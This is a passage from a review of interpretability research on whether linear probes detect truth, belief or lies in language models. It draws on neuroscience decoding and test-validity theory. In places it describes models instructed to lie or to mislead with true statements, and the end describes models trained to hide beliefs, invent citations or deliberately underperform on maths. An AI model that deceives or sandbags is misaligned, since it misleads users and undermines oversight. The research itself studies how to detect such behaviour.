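Von Klinski and colleagues then built a probe using training data that separate truth from compliance. A third of the data are affirmative statements, a third are negated statements, and a third are questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the model is told in the system prompt to answer "No" to every question, and is then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert both "Yes" and "No" as replies and label "Yes" as the honest one. The models gave the obedient wrong answer more than 99% of the probability, so the true answer in these examples is also the unlikely one.

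If a true statement counts as obeying a request for a fact, a probe that tracked only compliance would be right on about two thirds of this training set. Compliance no longer matches every label, so a probe can fit the labels better by tracking truth.

The researchers themselves say that the new probe's perfect scores for likelihood and compliance aren't surprising, since they designed its training data to separate these two from truth. The persona results are better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. The results were practically unchanged when the researchers removed the topic that the new data had added (chemical symbols) and kept the orders to answer wrongly, so the improvement doesn't come from a wider range of facts.

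Accuracy also depended on which token's activations the probe read. With the shared persona, the bare-statement probe scored only 0.607 when it read the last token of the answer. Switching to the marker that ends the model's turn raised the score to 0.898 before any other change.

The new probe did worst on fictional personas. With the shared persona, its AUROC on Llama was 0.892 for a wizard from Harry Potter and 1.000 for the conspiracy theorist. On Gemma 3, its AUROC for the wizard was only 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues think models may mix up real-world facts with facts about fictional worlds that their training text describes in detail.

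The Gemma 4 results are the clearest sign that there are more confounds to find. On that model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 with separate prompts, and it scored 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the tests for likelihood, persona belief and compliance. With the shared persona it scored 0.171, so something reversed the probe that the three tests had not detected.

The model may be answering the follow-up question in character. A flat-earther who has just said that the earth is round would believe he had lied. But the same reasoning should apply to Nora when she says "42", and the probe worked in her case. Perhaps a persona that the model has to act out affects the follow-up answer more than a private belief that it may ignore.

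### The words of a denial

Personas can be used to train a probe as well as to test one. Researchers average a model's activations while it plays deceptive characters, do the same for honest characters, and use the difference between the two averages as a direction for detecting lies, so they need no labelled lies. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tried this method in *The Geometry of Lies* on models that deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions despite having shown elsewhere that they know them.

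On Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge, while most of the honest answers are not. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge detects lies with an AUROC of 0.916, without using the activations. Al Zami and colleagues built one persona direction from characters who pretend not to know things. It flagged 88% of the lies and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge, but it also flagged 95% of the honest denials.

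They therefore selected the cases in which the reply was exactly "I do not know the answer." These included 78 lies and 112 honest replies. The three main persona directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721. That looks respectable against a chance level of 0.5, but 2.5% of randomly chosen directions scored above 0.733 on the same replies. The lies and the honest denials respond to different questions, and even a random direction can pick up some of that difference. A comparison with 0.5 would have made the persona directions look much more informative than they were. (On Mistral-Small-3.1, one persona direction did beat the random ones, with 0.784 against a limit of 0.755.)

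To separate knowledge from wording, Al Zami and colleagues gave the model questions it could answer and questions that nobody could, and inserted the same denials after both kinds. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds gave a direction that scored 0.793 on the identical replies from Llama and 0.840 on those from Mistral, both above the random limit. The score barely exceeded the limit on Qwen2.5 and didn't exceed it on Gemma 3, though the Gemma test had only 34 lies. These scores can't depend on the wording of the replies, but they might still depend on the wording of the questions, since a classifier given only the text could tell the answerable training questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time.

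## Does decodable information count as represented or used?

Even a decoder with no confounds would leave open whether the brain or the network does anything with the information it reads.

Many neuroscientists have relied on the decoder's dictum, which treats successful decoding as strong evidence of what the brain represents. Ritchie and colleagues argue that the dictum is false. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. A footprint in mud carries information about a shoe, but it isn't a representation in this sense because the information plays no role in the mud.

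### Why the dictum seemed reasonable

Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind the dictum as follows. If a decoder can tell two conditions apart, the activity must carry information about them. If the brain stores information in patterns of activity, other parts of the brain must be able to read those patterns, so any real neural code has to be decodable. Roughly speaking, a neuron weights its inputs and adds them up, as a linear decoder does. So if a linear decoder can extract the information, a neuron probably could too. This can lead people to conclude that the brain keeps the information in that form in order to use it.

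The argument holds only if the decoder is linear. Kamitani and Tong warned in 2005 that a nonlinear decoder might reflect the abilities of the algorithm rather than the tuning of anything in the brain. Few researchers would accept the dictum for nonlinear decoders.

Ritchie and colleagues call linear decoders "greedy" because they use any weighted sum that separates the conditions, whether or not any neuron computes that sum. Even in V1, which certainly represents orientation, researchers argued for years about what the decoders were picking up. In a region whose code is unknown, successful decoding is even weaker evidence of what the decoder has found.

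Decoding accuracy can also rank brain areas in the wrong order. Most neurons in area MT respond selectively to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 do. Yet Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from fMRI with 86% accuracy in V1 and only 65% in MT. Wang and colleagues later found a bias in how V1, but not MT, responds to different directions, which would explain the difference.

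### Would better decoding help, or a link to behaviour?

Ritchie and colleagues answer the objection that no careful scientist believes the dictum by listing studies and reviews that rely on it, several of them by people who developed the method. In 2007, for instance, Kriegeskorte and Bandettini defined decoding as "the reading out of representational content from measured activity".

The result for motion counts against another reply, which is to trust only the regions where decoding works best. That reply would also encourage people to treat poor decoding as evidence that a region lacks the information. Dubois and colleagues compared fMRI with recordings from single neurons in parts of the monkey brain that respond to faces. In the area farthest forward, single neurons strongly encoded the identity of a face, but a decoder couldn't recover it from the fMRI data.

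A more promising defence is to ask whether the decodable information predicts what people do. Williams and colleagues had volunteers tell shapes apart in a scanner. They could decode the shape's category from early visual areas equally well whether or not the person had answered correctly. In the lateral occipital complex, a later area that responds to objects, decoding worked only on correct trials, which suggests that behaviour depends on the information in that area.

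Ritchie and colleagues accept this as evidence but think it isn't sufficient. A region can hold information that correlates with what the brain acts on, but in a form the brain can't act on directly. For example, the retina's signals contain information about the identity of objects, but the brain can't act on it directly in that form.

They propose connecting activity to behaviour through a psychological model of how people make the judgement. For example, a researcher can ask people how similar pictures look and arrange the pictures in a space where similar ones are close together. If the activity patterns in a brain region have the same arrangement, that region is a better candidate for the basis of the judgements. Sha and colleagues did this with pictures of animals and objects. In the regions that matched people's judgements, the patterns seemed to lie along a scale from more to less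 animate, with no sharp division between living and non-living things.

This is a stronger test than decoding accuracy because it uses the detailed structure of the activity to predict behaviour. But it is still a correlation, and Ritchie and colleagues don't claim that the results so far establish what the brain represents.

### Decodable information that does not predict behaviour

Another test of this kind uses the distance between an activity pattern and the decoder's decision boundary. In standard theories of decision-making, evidence far from the boundary is clear and leads to a quick response. So if the brain categorises pictures using the same patterns as the decoder, people should be fastest to categorise the pictures whose patterns lie furthest from the boundary.

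In *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) applied this test across the visual system. They used two existing fMRI datasets, each from 15 people, one with 92 pictures and the other with 118. They trained a separate decoder on the small cluster of voxels around each voxel. They then checked whether a picture's distance from the decoder's boundary predicted how quickly other volunteers, 50 for each task, sorted it online.

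| Distinction | Voxels where it was decodable | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first dataset | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Animate or inanimate, second dataset | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, 0 for bodies |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 for either |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 0 for food, 154 for other objects |

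A researcher who relied on decoding alone might conclude that the brain uses every voxel in the first group to tell animals from objects. Requiring a link to reaction times excludes almost half of those voxels in the first dataset and more than three quarters in the second.

But the brain may still use information in the voxels that drop out. Only 27 of the 118 pictures in the second dataset showed animate things, so a real correlation could easily have missed significance. The brain might also combine information over a larger area than the decoder did, or use it for a different task. Grootswagers and colleagues also caution that a correlation in the voxels that passed shows only that the information is in a form the brain could use for sorting, because the people in the scanner were doing an unrelated task at the centre of the screen.

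Correlations with reaction time can also be confounded. Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Using neural distance to predict reaction time*, point out that earlier experiments hadn't controlled for visual properties such as shape. If animals with a typical animal outline are easier to recognise, a region that carries information only about outlines could predict how fast people recognise animals. When Ritchie and Op de Beeck varied shape and animacy independently, reaction times still correlated with neural distance.

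Singer, Karapetian and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and characterizing scene representations relevant for categorization behavior*, scanned 29 people looking at 60 photographs of scenes. A decoder could tell whether a scene was natural or man-made from activity in the parahippocampal place area, which responds more to scenes than to single objects. Unexpectedly, the distance of a scene's activity pattern from the decoder's boundary in this area didn't predict how quickly people made the same judgement, although it did in early visual cortex and the lateral occipital complex. In part of the right occipital cortex the relationship was reversed, and people were slower when the category signal was stronger. Singer and colleagues interpret this as interference, which suggests that information can affect a judgement without being its basis.

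### Unused information in language models

Researchers found a similar gap in language models soon after probing became popular. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites two results from 2021. Ravichander and colleagues found that models can encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy for a property doesn't necessarily reflect how much the property matters to the model's behaviour.

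A tiny network shows how this can happen. Suppose it classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and its last layer has just two units. The first, x, carries a noisy signal for sentiment, and the second, y, records exactly whether the review is in the past tense. The output is:

score = 5x + 0y

A probe for tense is right 100% of the time, but setting y to zero wouldn't change any of the network's answers. Setting x to zero would leave the network with no basis for its answers, even though a probe for sentiment might be right only 75% of the time. Ranking the two properties by probe accuracy would therefore reverse their order of importance to the network.

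Since then, researchers who study the inner workings of language models have relied more and more on interventions, in which they change an activation and see whether the output changes. People use these experiments to draw conclusions about both a component's causal relevance and its causal role, which Hu and colleagues distinguish. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the particular job it does, and the same change in behaviour is often compatible with several jobs.

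### Binary codes, living things and small things

Even if the brain uses a pattern of activity, the researcher's label may not describe what the pattern represents. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* demonstrates this with a simulation in which numbers have a binary code. The simulation decoded this code from the numbers' decimal features, even though the code doesn't use them, because the two systems map systematically onto each other.

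For example, four cells that stand for 8, 4, 2 and 1 can together encode any number from 0 to 15. For 12, the cells for 8 and 4 are on, and for 9, the cells for 8 and 1 are on. A linear decoder with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 9.5 can detect without error whether the number has a 1 in the tens column when written in decimal, even though nothing in the four cells corresponds to a tens column.

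Gessell, Geib and De Brigard describe a related problem, cross-cut categories, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*. In their example, a neuroscientist trains a decoder to distinguish living from non-living things and concludes that a certain pattern represents living things. A colleague later finds the data without the labels. All the living things in the pictures happen to be small and all the non-living things large, so the colleague trains a decoder for size, and it picks out exactly the same pattern. Nothing in the data favours either label. Size and being alive are perfectly aliased here, as were the variables in the ally trials that Jayabahu built.

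The obvious solution is a new experiment with large animals and small objects. Gessell and colleagues agree that this is the right step, but they point out that another category could always coincide with the new labels. They take a plausible example from research on the visual system. A well-known 2001 study reported patterns for bottles, chairs and other objects in part of the temporal and occipital cortex. A later experiment found that activity there varied with an object's real-world size, and another found that it varied with whether the object was animate. The pattern for a bottle might therefore represent a bottle, a thing smaller than a person, or a thing that doesn't move by itself.

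In principle, this applies to any measurement, and Gessell and colleagues accept that it applies to other kinds of brain imaging too. It matters in practice when someone can name a rival category that fits the data and that the system has some reason to track. Researchers have found many such categories for truth probes.

A further problem, called orthogonalization, arises when a decoder is applied to something outside its two categories. Suppose a decoder distinguishes cats from dogs by how friendly they are, because friendliness separates the two best. It will confidently classify a friendly teddy bear as a dog. A rabbit that is equally friendly and aloof will score in the middle, even though it is much more like a cat or a dog than the teddy bear is. So a middling score could mean that the new thing resembles both categories or neither. A truth probe's middle scores are ambiguous in the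 same way. If "France is hexagonal" scores 0.5, the model may treat the statement as partly true, may have no information about it, or may be processing it in a way unrelated to the probe's direction.

### True, likely, or either one?

Representations can be wrong. Gessell and colleagues explain this with examples from the philosopher Fred Dretske. If the spots on Tommy's face mean that he has measles, then he has measles. But a fuel gauge can indicate that there is petrol in the tank when it is empty, for example because sediment has jammed the needle. Like the gauge, a thought or belief can be wrong.

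Any account of what a state represents must therefore allow for error, which is hard to do. Suppose a state S in a language model occurs when the model reads true statements, but also when it reads likely falsehoods such as "The city of Paris is not in France". S is wrong about Paris if it represents truth, but right if it represents likelihood or "true or likely". If it represents "true or likely", it would never be wrong about anything that usually produces it. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and Jerry Fodor made it central to the debate in the 1980s. A decoder can't solve it, because it reveals only what S occurs with.

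True statements in the training text also tend to be likely ones, so both properties were usually present when S was produced during learning. This makes it hard to tell from S's causal history which property it represents. Fodor looked instead for an asymmetry between causes. A cow on a dark night may make someone think "horse", but only because real horses cause that thought. Horses would still cause it if cows never did. By the same reasoning, S would represent truth if likely falsehoods produced it only because truths do. But it is at least as plausible that true statements produce S because they are likely.

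On another view, what a brain region represents depends on its function. Baker and colleagues discuss the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. Suppose it responded in exactly the same way to an electrical socket that looks like a face. If the region has the task of finding other people, its response to the socket is a mistake. Without a task, we could just as well say that it correctly detects "a face or something that looks like one".

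But a language model has more than one candidate task. Its initial training rewards it for predicting text, which favours likelihood as the content of S. Later training may reward it for accurate answers, which favours truth. Training on prediction may also favour truth, since in Ravfogel and colleagues' toy network a signal for whether the first claim was true improves the prediction of the second. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that thinking in terms of useful information doesn't settle disagreements about which task matters.

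The remaining candidate is use, or what the rest of the system does with the state. Baker and colleagues show its limits with the example of a frog. Cells in the frog's optic tectum respond to small dark moving spots, and this response makes the frog snap at prey. The frog will also snap at cardboard shaped and moved like a worm. Philosophers still dispute whether the cells represent "frog food" or "small moving object", although they agree on what the frog does with the signal.

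For language models, use is still the most helpful of these answers because it leads to experiments. If later layers use S when the model evaluates an unlikely truth or a likely falsehood, a researcher can find out whether S shifts the output towards "true" or "false". That may never satisfy a philosopher who wants S to have a unique content, but it would help people who rely on a truth probe predict when it will fail.

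### Why more labels may not isolate truth

Levinstein and Herrmann also doubt on conceptual grounds that labelled data can isolate truth. Because the labels must be reliable, the data can't include statements such as "We are morally responsible for our choices" or a disputed claim about the minimum wage. Among the statements that remain, the true ones are also verifiable, socially acceptable to assert and accepted by scientists, and the false ones usually aren't.

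Better data can separate some of these properties from truth. Obscure facts, for example, are true without being commonly believed. But nobody can build a labelled set of truths that people can't verify, so a probe that tracks "true and verifiable" would pass every test with reliable labels. This is a serious limitation for anyone who hopes to use probes on questions that humans can't answer. The limitation doesn't show that probes have learned such a property, and a model might not represent verifiability in a way that a linear probe could detect.

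They also question whether a probe's output belongs to the model. Suppose someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't his beliefs, and he buys shares according to his own predictions.

Training gives a probe the same freedom, because its weights can change sign if a signal is inversely related to the truth. To rule this out, Levinstein and Herrmann borrow three conditions from Harding. A pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. A probe's accuracy tests only the first condition.

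### What changing an activation can show

Gessell and colleagues expect that solid evidence for representation in the brain will require interventions, such as electrical stimulation, because observation yields only correlations. Interventions are much easier in a language model. Marks and Tegmark began with patching, which replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another.

They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved the activations. Then they copied the Toronto activations into the Chicago run, for one token and one layer at a time. After each swap, they measured how far the model's output probabilities had shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

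Three groups of activations made a difference: those at the name of the city, those at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer, and those at the last word of the statement and its full stop. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the third group stores whether the statement is true, and they looked for truth directions there. By changing activations along the directions they found, they could make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

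So the model's answer depends on these activations, whereas the tense unit in the tiny network above was unused. No probe could have shown this dependence. But the result doesn't establish that the activations represent truth. "Toronto is in Canada" is both true and a likelier sentence than "Chicago is in Canada", so the swapped activations may differ in both truth and likelihood.

The same ambiguity affects steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the activations. Let T be the strength of a truth signal in the activations and L the strength of a likelihood signal. Suppose the model's preference for "TRUE" is:

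A = aT + bL

Here a and b measure how much the model relies on each signal. A vector that raises T by 2 and L by 3 changes the preference by 2a + 3b. If the researcher observes a change of 6, the model could be using only truth (a = 3, b = 0), only likelihood (a = 0, b = 2) or some of each.

| Change to the activations | Model that uses only truth | Model that uses only likelihood | Model that uses both (a = 1.5, b = 1) |
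|---|---|---|---|
| T up by 2, L up by 3 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| T up by 2, L unchanged | +6 | 0 | +3 |
| T unchanged, L up by 3 | 0 | +6 | +3 |

Only the lower two rows distinguish the models. There is also some evidence that b isn't zero in practice, since Marks and Tegmark could sometimes change a language model's answers with a direction derived only from likely and unlikely text.

How much a steering vector mixes truth with likelihood depends on the statements used to build it. A common steering vector is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. If half the statements are true and truth has a correlation of r with log probability, the average log probabilities of true and false statements differ by 2r standard deviations. On LLaMA-2-70B, r was 0.85 for the affirmative statements about cities, so true statements averaged 1.70 standard deviations higher than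 false ones. For the negated statements, r was −0.63, so true statements averaged 1.26 standard deviations lower. In an equal mixture of the two sets, the difference shrinks to about 0.22, provided that log probabilities are equally spread out in both. A vector built from the mixture should therefore carry much less of the likelihood signal, but probably still some.

Negated statements would also improve the patching experiment. "Chicago is not in Canada" is true but probably less likely as text than the false "Toronto is not in Canada". If a researcher copied activations from the Chicago statement into the model's run on the Toronto statement and the output shifted towards "TRUE", a simple preference for likely text couldn't explain the shift.

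The best direction for reading a property isn't always the best one for changing it. Suppose the direction for truth overlaps with the direction for another feature that varies between statements, such as topic. Logistic regression will tilt the probe away from the truth direction to avoid interference from topic. This makes classification more accurate, but pushing activations along the tilted direction is less effective at changing only the truth feature. Marks and Tegmark found that directions computed as the difference between the average activations for true and false statements classified about as well as those from other methods and influenced the model's answers more.

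An intervention's side effects can make a component seem more or less important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupted their song, but the birds recovered after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had apparently disturbed other circuits that could function without that region. When researchers disable some of a language model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, later components partly compensate. So a component may contribute to a behaviour even if removing it has little effect.

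### Where a network is easier to study than a brain

Several of the problems with brain decoders don't arise in language models. Researchers can read every activation in a model exactly, whereas in fMRI, blood vessels can delay the signal or carry it into a neighbouring voxel. The same prompt produces practically the same activations each time, and statements run separately don't affect one another, so there is no equivalent of the slow drift that let EEG decoders identify blocks of photographs. A decoder may find nothing in an fMRI scan just because the voxels are too coarse, as with the monkeys' face cells. Coarse measurement can't explain why a linear probe finds nothing in a model, although the information might still be in a form that the probe can't read.

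Brains and language models differ even more in how researchers can intervene on them. Electrical stimulation of the fusiform face area makes people see face-like features, and damage to it impairs face recognition. Baker and colleagues count this as evidence that the brain uses the activity there, but note that such methods usually affect a whole region at once. In a language model, a researcher can change one number at one token, keep everything else the same, and repeat the test on thousands of prompts.

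However, precise access to an activation doesn't settle what it represents. Gessell and colleagues make this point about Hubel and Wiesel's recordings of single cells in V1 that responded to edges of a particular orientation. One theory is that these cells represent edges, while predictive coding holds that they signal a mismatch between what the brain expects and the input from the eye. The recordings were direct, and the disagreement is about which theory should be used to interpret them.

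Even an exact record of every neuron or activation wouldn't remove a confound that comes from the material. A picture of a grating would still have an edge, and the two labels would still be indistinguishable on Jayabahu's ally trials.

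## What would show that a probe measures truth or belief?

Nobody can look up what a language model believes and compare it with a probe's score. Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as anxiety, and in the 1950s they worked out how to test a measurement when there is nothing better to check it against.

### Measuring without a gold standard

Anyone can check a kitchen scale with a known weight. Checking an anxiety questionnaire against a psychiatrist's ratings is less conclusive, because the ratings may be no more accurate than the questionnaire. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, treat this as a problem of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports the claim that a test measures the intended property.

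They propose testing a whole web of predictions, which they call a nomological network (a network of laws). In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure either anxiety or academic ambition. The scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of the students' tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. No single result is decisive, but together they fit a test of anxiety better than a test of ambition.

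A probe that measures truth should give high scores to true negations, unlikely truths and true answers that break an instruction. A probe that measures belief should also be wrong about the world sometimes, because models are. Cronbach and Meehl similarly argue that an intelligence-test item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, because some young children are cleverer than some older ones. If a probe classifies obscure facts perfectly in a model that seems not to have learned a third of them, it is probably reading something other than the model's beliefs.

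They also mention experiments in which people took a test under different instructions, such as "tell the truth" or "make yourself look good to an employer". If the instructions change the scores a lot, the test can't be measuring only a stable trait. The persona and compliance tests apply much the same check to probes.

Their thermometer example offers some hope for questions that people can't label. People first judged heat by touch, and they had reason to use the mercury column only because its readings roughly agreed with what they felt. But it also gave more regular results than touch did (samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading), and the kinetic theory of heat later explained why. We now trust the thermometer when it disagrees with touch. A probe trained on easy facts could in principle become just as trustworthy on hard ones, but it would have to show regularities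 that nobody had trained into it, and we would need a theory that explained them.

### Two probes that agree for the wrong reason

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, ask for two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is a lack of close agreement with measures of other traits. Both are necessary because every test score depends on the method as well as the trait, and can depend mostly on the method.

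In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of honesty correlated 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but only 0.12 with honesty scores from a word-association test. The scores depended far more on the method of measurement than on the trait the researchers were trying to measure. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that honest children tend to be polite.

Suppose a researcher has two truth probes, A and B, and a third probe that detects without error whether a reply follows its instructions. In the invented correlations below, the first column of numbers is for an ordinary test set. The other two are predictions for a new test set in which half the true replies and half the false ones follow their instructions.

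| Pair of probes | Ordinary test set | New set, if A and B read compliance | New set, if A and B read truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe A and truth probe B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Truth probe A and compliance probe | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Truth probe B and compliance probe | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

On the ordinary set, A and B have a correlation of 0.60 with each other, but their correlations with the compliance probe are higher, at 0.80 and 0.75. The product of those two figures is 0.60, exactly the correlation A and B would have if they shared nothing except compliance. Yet two real truth probes could give the same three figures if the true replies in the ordinary set were always the obedient ones. The new set separates these explanations, but the correlation between A and B doesn't help, because it is 0.60 in every column.

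The new set also gives an upper bound on how well the probe can measure truth. Cronbach and Meehl suppose that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which is irrelevant to creativity by definition. At least 0.40², or 16%, of the variation in scores is then unrelated to creativity. Similarly, a correlation of 0.80 with compliance in the new set would mean that at least 64% of the variation in A's scores is unrelated to truth.

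Agreement between probes is even weaker evidence if they were trained on the same statements. Campbell and Fiske count agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability, and agreement between very different methods as evidence of validity. Two probes with the same training data are closer to the first case, like two halves of one questionnaire.

### Does the property have to cause the score?

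Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test is valid for measuring a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations with other tests may be evidence of validity, but they aren't part of its definition.

The causal view conflicts with both older accounts. Cronbach and Meehl think that researchers can adopt an interpretation of a test but never prove it correct, and that they should report how valid a test is rather than just whether it is valid. Borsboom and his co-authors think a test is either valid or not, regardless of what anyone has found out about it. Campbell and Fiske would reject a test that correlates too highly with a test of something else. On the causal view, the tests might correlate only because the things they measure do. For example, a thermometer is still valid in a town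 where temperature closely follows the hours of daylight.

The causal view seems right about the ordinary test set above, where the high correlations with compliance don't show which property drives the scores. It is less helpful for finding out which property does. It also implies that a probe can measure a model's beliefs only if the model has some, and no amount of prediction can satisfy that condition.

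A probe computes its score from activations, so the activations always cause the score. To apply the causal view, a researcher therefore has to find out which property of the statement caused those activations. One way to investigate this is to change whether a statement is true while keeping its likelihood and its compliance the same. Steering tests whether the activations affect the model's output, which is a separate question. A probe could therefore be a valid measure of truth even if the model doesn't use the signal the probe reads, just as the tiny network didn't use tense. But that signal wouldn't be a belief, because a belief has to have some effect on what its holder does.

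### Truth, belief, role or intent

Cronbach and Meehl warn that two researchers can disagree about whether the same evidence shows that a test measures aggressiveness, if only one of them counts repressed hostility as aggressive. Research on lie detectors has a similar problem, because a probe might be meant to detect any of at least five things: whether a statement is true in the world, what the model believes, what its default assistant believes, what the persona it is playing believes, or whether the model intends to deceive.

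| What the model says | True in the world? | Does the default assistant believe it? | Does the persona believe it? | Intended to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to lie, it says that Paris is in Spain | No | No | No persona | Yes |
| Playing a sincere flat-earther, it says that the earth is flat | No | No | Yes | No |
| As the assistant, it repeats an error from its training | No | Yes | No persona | No |
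| Told to lie, it gives an answer that it wrongly takes to be false | Yes | No | No persona | Yes |
| Playing a company spokesperson, it hides a fault behind a misleading truth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table has no column for the model's own belief because nobody knows whether that belief stays the same when the role changes. If it does, the column would match the default assistant's belief in every row, but if a role can replace it, the two would differ in the flat-earther row. Von Klinski and colleagues avoided the question by scoring answers against what the default assistant consistently says.

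Berger (2026) discusses the last row in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, using an example from an American perjury case. When a Mr Bronston was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, he replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. The reply was true, but it wrongly suggested that he had never had personal accounts there.

Berger wrote three possible replies to each of 97 questions: an honest one, a lie, and one that is misleading but not false. For a question about what hippos eat, the misleading reply is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When told to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading reply 74 times, Llama-3.1-8B 67 times, and Mistral-7B only 22 times. Choosing at random would give about 32.

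Berger then trained truth probes on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, presented either alone or as answers to a question, and applied the probes to the three kinds of reply. The table shows the share of replies that each probe flagged as false.

| Model and training format | Lies | Misleading replies | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bare statements | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| Llama, dialogue | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
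| Gemma, bare statements | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemma, dialogue | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |
| Mistral, bare statements | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Mistral, dialogue | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |

Berger concludes that truth probes have a blind spot for deception without lying, since those trained on bare statements miss about half of it. A detection rate like 53.6% is too low if the probes are meant to detect deception. If they are meant to track truth, it is too high, because the misleading replies aren't false and the probes should flag them no more often than honest ones.

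Training on dialogue helped the probes detect misleading replies in all three models, and Berger suggests that these probes may partly pick up deceptiveness. They can't have picked up the model's intent, because Berger inserted every reply in this experiment and the model had no instruction to deceive. A simpler explanation is that the probes learned to recognise correct answers, since the true statements in the dialogue training data were also correct answers to the question. Such a probe would flag the remark about predators, which doesn't answer the question about hippos. This would also explain why the Mistral probe flagged more misleading replies than lies.

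To detect deception, Berger proposes probing for what the model represents as true and what it represents its listener as believing, then comparing the two. This comes closer to measuring deception than a single probe does, but it requires both probes to be valid.

### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling something in a model a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to some degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

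Accuracy means that the representation should mostly be right about things the model can be expected to know. One reason for this requirement is that true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. Another comes from the philosophy of interpretation, which holds that someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language has to assume the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, before working out what they think about less obvious ones, such as monetary policy. But accuracy alone can't identify belief, because settled truths have other properties in common that a probe could track instead.

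Coherence means that the representation should be logically consistent and change little when a statement is rephrased. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get about the same score. Scores for combined statements should also be consistent with the scores for their parts. If a probe's scores are probabilities, and it gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Proust was French", its score for both being true has to lie between 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7 and 0.8. This test doesn't require knowing the right answers, so it also works on disputed questions. But coherence is not enough on its own, because what is true in a consistent work of fiction is also coherent, and so are the beliefs of a consistent flat-earther.

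Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition requires that one way of decoding work for every subject. A direction for truth that flips between geography and arithmetic would fail it. They admit that the condition is partly for our convenience, because a uniform representation lets us read beliefs on subjects where we have no labels. The evidence is mixed, since truth probes can transfer well to negations but did poorly on longer lists of cities. A model might track truth in a piecemeal way that current probes can't follow, so a failure of uniformity could reflect the limits of the probes.

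The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If a researcher pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should start to recommend the newspaper. This is hard to test because what a belief leads to depends on the model's goal. True beliefs help a model whether its goal is to inform or to mislead, but what it says will differ.

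Meeting all four conditions is much harder than meeting any one, but they still rely partly on accuracy to distinguish the default assistant's beliefs from a persona's. A convincing flat-earther persona could be coherent and use its false beliefs to answer questions on many subjects, so it would fail mainly on accuracy. Requiring accuracy makes sense if beliefs are meant to explain success, but it is awkward for anyone who wants a probe to reveal that a model has come to believe something false. Herrmann and Levinstein plan to establish the method on true beliefs before extending it to false ones, which assumes that the model stores both in the same way.

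### Models with something to hide

To test a lie detector, researchers need independent evidence of what the model believes, because otherwise they can't tell which of its answers are lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe that it is blue, in which case it is lying. But it may also have come to believe that the sky is green, or may produce the words as a reflex. In those two cases a lie detector is right not to flag the answer, but a researcher who had labelled the answer a lie would count this as an error.

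Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of publicly available models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. So they trained 13 of their own from two versions of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. Some were trained to assume that the user is a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. Others were trained to invent citations on AI safety or to deliberately do badly on maths questions in English.

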